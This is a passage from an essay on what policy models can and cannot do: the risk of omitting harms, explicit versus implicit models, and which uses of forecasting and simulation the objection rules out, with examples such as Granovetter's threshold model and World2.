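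The result depends on which models the analysts include. The safeguard holds in all four, so the analysts should add a fifth in which a government with little to fear from its citizens ignores it. A measure that works in every model may still fail against a harm that none of them includes.

### The model that nobody writes down

People who refuse to build a model still make assumptions. A minister who says that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation, is relying on a causal claim about how quickly new work appears. Epstein argued in "Why Model?" that the choice is between explicit and implicit models. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) adds that writing a model formally can reveal thresholds that a verbal account often obscures, such as the one in Granovetter's crowd.

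An explicit model also lets critics see what is missing. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (2026) models how corruption and the relationships that support it strengthen each other. Political power is an outcome in the model and has no effect on corruption, an omission that the paper states and explains. A reader who thinks that powerful people can protect corrupt networks can see that the model would need an arrow from political power back to corruption.

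Defenders of modelling sometimes take this reply too far. It shows that everyone uses some kind of model, but not that written models are better. A clerk's unwritten sense of which claimants need help may be more accurate than a map with nine variables. Numbers can also give a poor model undeserved authority, as Forrester's appearance before Congress did for World2.

### Which uses the objection defeats

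The objection rules out long-range prediction. Nobody can responsibly use a model to predict that people in a given country will have lost 40 per cent of their influence by 2045, or to estimate how likely that is, because new categories, people's reactions and unmeasured details could all change the outcome by then. The objection does not always rule out narrow forecasts over a year or two. An analyst can forecast what share of a benefits agency's decisions AI will make next year, because the category will still exist, and then check the forecast and correct it.

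A simulation can help explain a pattern by showing that a mechanism is enough to produce it, as Granovetter's threshold model does for sudden riots. Evidence about people's actual thresholds could count against that explanation. However, the simulation cannot rule out that a different mechanism produced the pattern.

Models can still be used to compare policies when the ranking of the options holds across models with different structures. Such comparisons don't protect against harms that every model omits, which is a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse and measures that preserve people's ability to notice and respond to problems.

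The objection matters least when a map is used to build shared understanding, since a group can discuss it without believing that the map is complete. A participant may even notice a missing category because they cannot find their own experience on the map. The group can still fall into the formalism trap if it comes to treat its definition of influence as settled, or if it hands the finished map to officials who cannot change it.
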